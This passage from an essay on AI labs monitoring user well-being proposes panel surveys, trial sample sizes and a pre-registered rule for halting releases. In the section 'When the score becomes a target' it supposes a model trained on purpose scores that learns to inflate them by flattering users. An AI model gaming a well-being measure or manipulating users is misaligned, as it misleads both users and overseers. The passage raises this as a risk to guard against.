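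Conversation classifiers can provide earlier warnings. Anthropic found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. It couldn't tell whether people were using Claude differently or whether different people were giving feedback. Surveying the panel at the time might have settled this.

Privacy limits what classifiers can detect. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) explains that Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations looked only at clusters of conversations from many users, which made emotional dependency hard to study. Anthropic has since said that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges, and that studying each user's conversations together could help it respond to sustained patterns. A lab could do this for panel members who consent. For Dana,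 it could count the Mondays on which she asked for her priorities and measure how much she changed in each draft.

Testing a model before release can warn a lab of possible problems. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues had ten models hold 48,540 simulated conversations and scored them on 809 measures. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of checks and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. For learning and skill development, the figures were only 45.9% and 16.3%. These scores suggest that a lab should ask real users about competence after each major release, although they can't show that anyone was harmed, because simulated users have no skills to lose.

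None of these four methods compares using AI with not using it. To make that comparison, the lab would pay outsiders to run an abstention trial about every two years. Zhao and colleagues paid people in their longer group up to $102.25. A trial in which 3,200 people gave up AI for two weeks and another 3,200 gave it up for a day should pay both groups the same. At $102.25 each, the payments would cost about $650,000.

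### How many people the programme needs

When a study compares two equal groups, the number of people who must finish in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD units, and *r* is the correlation between people's starting and later scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. Without starting scores, *r* is set to zero, and detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. If *r* is .70, starting scores explain about half of the variation in later scores, and the number needed falls to about 800 per group.

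The lab needs still more people if it tests more than once. With four independent tests a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − .95⁴, or nearly 19%. Requiring *p* < .0125 each time brings this back to about 5% but takes 42% more people. A trial that repeatedly checks the same growing set of data needs only about 2% more if it sets a very strict threshold for the early checks and nearly the usual one at the end.

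| People needed in each group | To detect 0.10 SD | To detect 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
| No starting scores | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| With starting scores (*r* = .70) | 800 | 3,200 |
| With starting scores and four tests a year | 1,140 | 4,550 |
| The same, if 30% drop out | 1,630 | 6,500 |

Dropout can shrink the sample far more than this. Only 28% of the people in Anthropic's first survey completed the second. At that rate, a lab that needed 3,200 people in each group at the end would have to start with about 11,200 in each. A panel of 10,000 is enough only if it keeps at least 64% of its members, so the lab should spend money on reminders and participant payments before further recruitment. Recruiting more people also restores only precision, and can't correct the bias that arises when those who leave differ from those who stay.

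Small subgroups of users need separate recruitment. If 5% of users mainly want companionship, a trial with 3,200 people per arm will include about 160 of them in each. The estimate for them will have a margin of error of 0.16 SD, so the lab could easily miss a serious loss. It should invite extra companion users, then give each of them less weight when calculating the average for all users. It can find them by asking people what they use AI for, which is less intrusive than searching their conversations.

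Testing whether AI affects one kind of user more than another takes more people still. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between the effects on two equally common kinds of user takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.10 SD.

Children and teenagers may be the hardest group to cover. Signals leaves out users who say they are under 18, and so did both 2025 studies by OpenAI and MIT. A lab could pay for questions in an existing youth survey, whose researchers already have procedures for parental consent.

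### A decision rule written in advance

A lab that sees the results before deciding what counts as harm can nearly always find a reason to carry on. The example criteria below apply to a new version that half the panel receives six months before the rest. The lab would publish them, with the exact questions and analysis, before anyone got the new version. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals adjusted for starting scores, and the comparison includes everyone assigned to either version.

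1. The main outcome is purpose six months after assignment.
2. If the whole interval for purpose is below zero and the estimate is −0.05 SD or lower, the lab halts the wider release until it has changed the version and tested it again. It does this whatever happens to satisfaction.
3. If the interval for life satisfaction also lies above −0.05 SD, and the interval for the difference between the two effects lies below zero, the lab reports divergence.
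4. If the whole interval for purpose is above −0.05 SD, the lab may go ahead.
5. Any other result is undecided. The lab collects more data and may not call the version safe.
6. The lab applies rules 2, 4 and 5 separately to people aged 18 to 24 and to companion users. For them it uses a limit of −0.10 SD and 97.5% intervals, because testing two groups doubles the chances of a false alarm.
7. An outside group publishes the result within six months, whatever it is.

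With 3,200 people finishing in each half, the rule would work as follows.

| Effect on purpose | Effect on life satisfaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.07 ± 0.035 | +0.01 ± 0.035 | Halt the release and report divergence |
| −0.07 ± 0.035 | −0.06 ± 0.035 | Halt the release and report a general loss of well-being |
| −0.03 ± 0.035 | +0.04 ± 0.035 | Undecided |
| 0.00 ± 0.035 | +0.04 ± 0.035 | Go ahead |

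In the third row, the interval for purpose runs from −0.065 to +0.005 SD, so it includes losses larger than the limit. This is the result a company will be most tempted to treat as a pass, because people are happier and the loss of purpose isn't statistically significant. Collecting more data amounts to a second test, so the published plan has to allow for it from the start.

The lab would use the cheaper methods to decide when to run an extra comparison. It might commit to starting one within three months if the average purpose score in the quarterly survey was at least 0.05 SD lower than a year earlier, with *p* < .0125, or if classifier flags rose by half and human reviewers confirmed that the rise was real.

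The limit of 0.05 SD is a judgement. A stricter limit of 0.03 SD would need nearly three times as many people, and a looser one would allow losses that add up over several releases. Five versions that each lowered purpose by 0.03 SD would together lower it by 0.15 SD, and the rule might not stop any of them. The lab should therefore keep a small random group on an old version for a year or more and compare it with everyone else.

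### Consent, paternalism and incentives

A lab should compare versions only among panel members who have agreed to take part, with approval from an ethics committee outside the company. Members should be able to leave without losing access to the product. Companies routinely test new versions without asking each user, but a lab that tests a version it suspects could weaken people's sense of purpose is knowingly exposing them to a possible harm. Facebook researchers caused an outcry in 2014 when they reported that they had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds without asking them. People who agree may differ from other users, but the quarterly survey would show by how much.

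Some people will object that an AI company shouldn't decide whether their lives have enough purpose. Dana may think free evenings are worth losing some skill at drafting, and she may be right. The programme leaves that judgement to users, because the scores come from their own answers and the results concern averages. The objection is stronger when a lab acts on those results. A lab that made its assistant refuse to plan Dana's week would be overruling her. The assistant could instead offer to help her write her own plan, or occasionally ask which tasks she wants to keep, as Reflect does.

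Commercial pressure is harder to answer. OpenAI's Nick Turley said on the podcast BG2Pod that he cares a lot about long-term retention and "would put all my points there". Retention is a better target than clicks, since people tend to abandon products that don't help them. But users who have lost confidence in working alone have an extra reason to stay. A company could find that the version with the best retention also lowers users' sense of purpose, and the managers who have to halt it might be the ones whose bonuses depend on retention. A published rule makes the result more embarrassing to ignore, but it would help more to give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth.

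A company can also publish only the results that suit it. Anthropic did publish the fall in capability, an unflattering result. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, found the results plausible but still noted the company's conflict of interest. Readers can't know how many unflattering studies a company has withheld. If the lab publicly registers every comparison before starting it, readers can at least see which results were never published.

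### When the score becomes a target

Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the company uses what it learns about people's well-being to improve its models and products. That is the reason to measure it, but if a lab trained a model to raise users' purpose scores, the model might learn to raise them without improving anyone's life. For example, it could tell Dana every Friday how much her work matters to the charity. The experiment with words such as "happy" suggested that small cues can shift ratings of meaning, and a chatbot that talks with someone every day has many chances to give such cues.

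A lab should never use the survey scores as a reward in training. The model shouldn't have access to the list of panel members or the survey schedule, and survey invitations should never appear in the chat. Participants might still mention a survey to the assistant, so the lab should also check whether the assistant starts talking more about meaning and purpose when they do.

Choosing between versions creates a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose a lab tested 20 equally good versions on 3,200 people each and released the one with the highest purpose score. By chance alone, that version would score about 0.02 SD above the average of all 20. After enough rounds of this, the lab could report steady progress although nothing had improved. The lab should retest the chosen version on new people before claiming a gain.

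The best protection is to keep some measures that nobody tries to improve, such as people's own projects, how well they do a task without AI, and how many colleagues asked for their help that week. If purpose scores rose for a year while these stayed flat or fell, the lab should suspect that its model had learned to influence users' answers.

### Access for outsiders

Outsiders could hold the company to its rule only if they had access to its data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. Stanford and Oxford each analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed a similar number from Claude Code. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final plans before the analyses ran. The pilot shows that outsiders can investigate their own questions without reading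 people's chats, but a sample of conversations doesn't show how users' lives changed.

Safety evaluation is another precedent, since AI companies have already let METR and other outside groups test new models before release.

A university team could play the same role in monitoring well-being. It would need the survey answers, the usage totals and the records of who received which version. It wouldn't need the conversations or the model's inner workings, so the company would have fewer trade secrets to protect than it does with safety evaluators. Users would have more at stake, because the data are about them. They should give consent to both the university and the company, and the data should stay on a secure system that neither can copy from.

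The terms should let the company correct errors and remove trade secrets, but not withhold effect sizes. They should also limit any delay to a fixed number of weeks. The university should draw the random samples and assign panel members to versions. If the company did, an outsider could check the calculations and still not know whether the comparison had been fair.
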